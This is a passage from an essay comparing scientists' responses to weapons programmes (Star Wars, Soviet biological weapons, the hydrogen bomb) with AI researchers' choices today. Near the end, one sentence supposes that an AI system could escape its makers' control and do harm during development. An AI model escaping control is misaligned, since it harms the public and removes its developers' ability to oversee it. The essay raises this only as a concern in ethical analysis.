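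It did not stop the programme. Companies and government laboratories did most of the work, and the Pentagon reported plenty of applications from universities. The government renamed the programme in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and kept developing missile defences.

### A rival that did not exist

Ken Alibek, born Kanatjan Alibekov, trained as a doctor in the Soviet army and rose to be deputy head of Biopreparat, the organisation that secretly developed biological weapons behind a civilian front. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), he described his first assignment. An official told him that the Soviet Union had signed a treaty prohibiting such work, but that the Americans had signed it too and were lying. Alibek believed him. He had heard since childhood that the capitalist countries wanted to destroy his own.

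The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969. In December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet delegation that inspected American sites, including a former weapons plant in Arkansas, and saw that the Americans had no programme. He resigned within weeks and left for the United States in 1992. By then the Soviet programme had continued for roughly two decades after the American one ended, and tens of thousands of people had worked on it.

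Alibek is a defector, and specialists have questioned some of his claims, but others have confirmed that the programme existed and how large it was. The Soviets may also have had some reason to believe in a secret American programme. Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat who had negotiated arms treaties with Moscow, argued in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed them false reports of one. If Garthoff was right, American intelligence helped give Soviet scientists their justification.

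Refusing to work on the Soviet biological weapons programme could be risky because the KGB watched the staff closely. Nobody could publish objections to it either, since it officially didn't exist. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

### When disapproval held

Biological weapons were the only weapons in these cases that a treaty already banned. Despite a strong norm against them, the ban failed almost completely inside the Soviet Union. The work was kept secret from doctors and biologists abroad who would have condemned it, and the people who did know about it depended on the state for their jobs, homes and safety.

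No treaty barred scientists from accepting Star Wars money, but almost everything else favoured the pledge to refuse it. Physicists had debated missile defence in public since the late 1960s, the science was open enough for outsiders to check, and a professor who refused the money could carry on with her career. She could also answer appeals to patriotism by saying that the system would make her country less safe.

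The hydrogen bomb is an intermediate case. The debate stayed mostly secret until Truman was about to decide, and nearly all the objectors had helped build the atomic bomb, so it was hard to say what rule Teller had broken. Even so, disapproval slowed recruitment for more than a year, as Bradbury and the board that judged Oppenheimer both complained. It faded once American soldiers were fighting in Korea and the physics had become too interesting to pass up. Twelve leading physicists had condemned the hydrogen bomb in February 1950, but they asked only for a promise not to use it first and did not tell colleagues to refuse to work on it.

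Scientists' disapproval never stopped any of these programmes. At most, it changed who did the work and how quickly. Someone who refuses to work on a programme because they expect to halt it will probably be disappointed, although Rotblat left for other reasons.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks

Governments employed or funded nearly all the weapons scientists and owned their secrets. An AI researcher can quit, join a rival firm, criticise her old employer or start her own company. No official can end her career by withdrawing a clearance, as Strauss ended Oppenheimer's work for the government, unless the government takes over the field in a new Manhattan Project, which some Americans want. Commercial secrecy is also weaker than military secrecy, and protests at AI companies have been far more public than Szilard's petition. But few weapons scientists stood to get rich from the weapon,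 and no company sold it.

The United States is not at war with China, whereas Rotblat and his colleagues worked while Germany was occupying their countries and killing their families. The Cold War cases are closer to the present rivalry, and they suggest that peacetime scruples can change quickly. Bethe said in February 1950 that a war might alter his decision, and within a few months one did. A crisis over Taiwan could have the same effect on AI researchers who now favour slowing down.

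Commercial uses also make it harder to decide what to refuse. The advisers of 1949 could single out the hydrogen bomb partly because they knew of no peaceful use for it. A frontier model can write software, help with medical research and plan a cyberattack, so colleagues who object to building it also have to object to much useful work. Pledges are harder to check because a developer can improve a model without causing anything like the explosion that Fermi and Rabi counted on detecting. Gibbons (2026) points out another difference in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, which is that the heads of AI companies can decide on their own to release powerful models to the public, and the harm may come later, when other people misuse them.

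Teller's division of responsibility works less well for AI than it did for bombs. He could say that scientists only built the weapon and elected leaders would decide whether to use it, because a hydrogen bomb does nothing until someone sets it off. An AI system that escaped its makers' control could do harm during development, before any official had made a decision. Some of the responsibility that Teller passed to the voters would then stay with its developers.

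Rotblat could also tell when his reason for working on the bomb no longer applied, because it depended on whether Germany had abandoned its own. Chinese companies will go on building AI to sell it, whatever their government intends, so a researcher who joined an American company to keep China from getting ahead will probably never hear that China has given up. She would have to decide in advance what evidence would show that her reason no longer applied, such as a lead of a certain length or an agreement that both sides were keeping.
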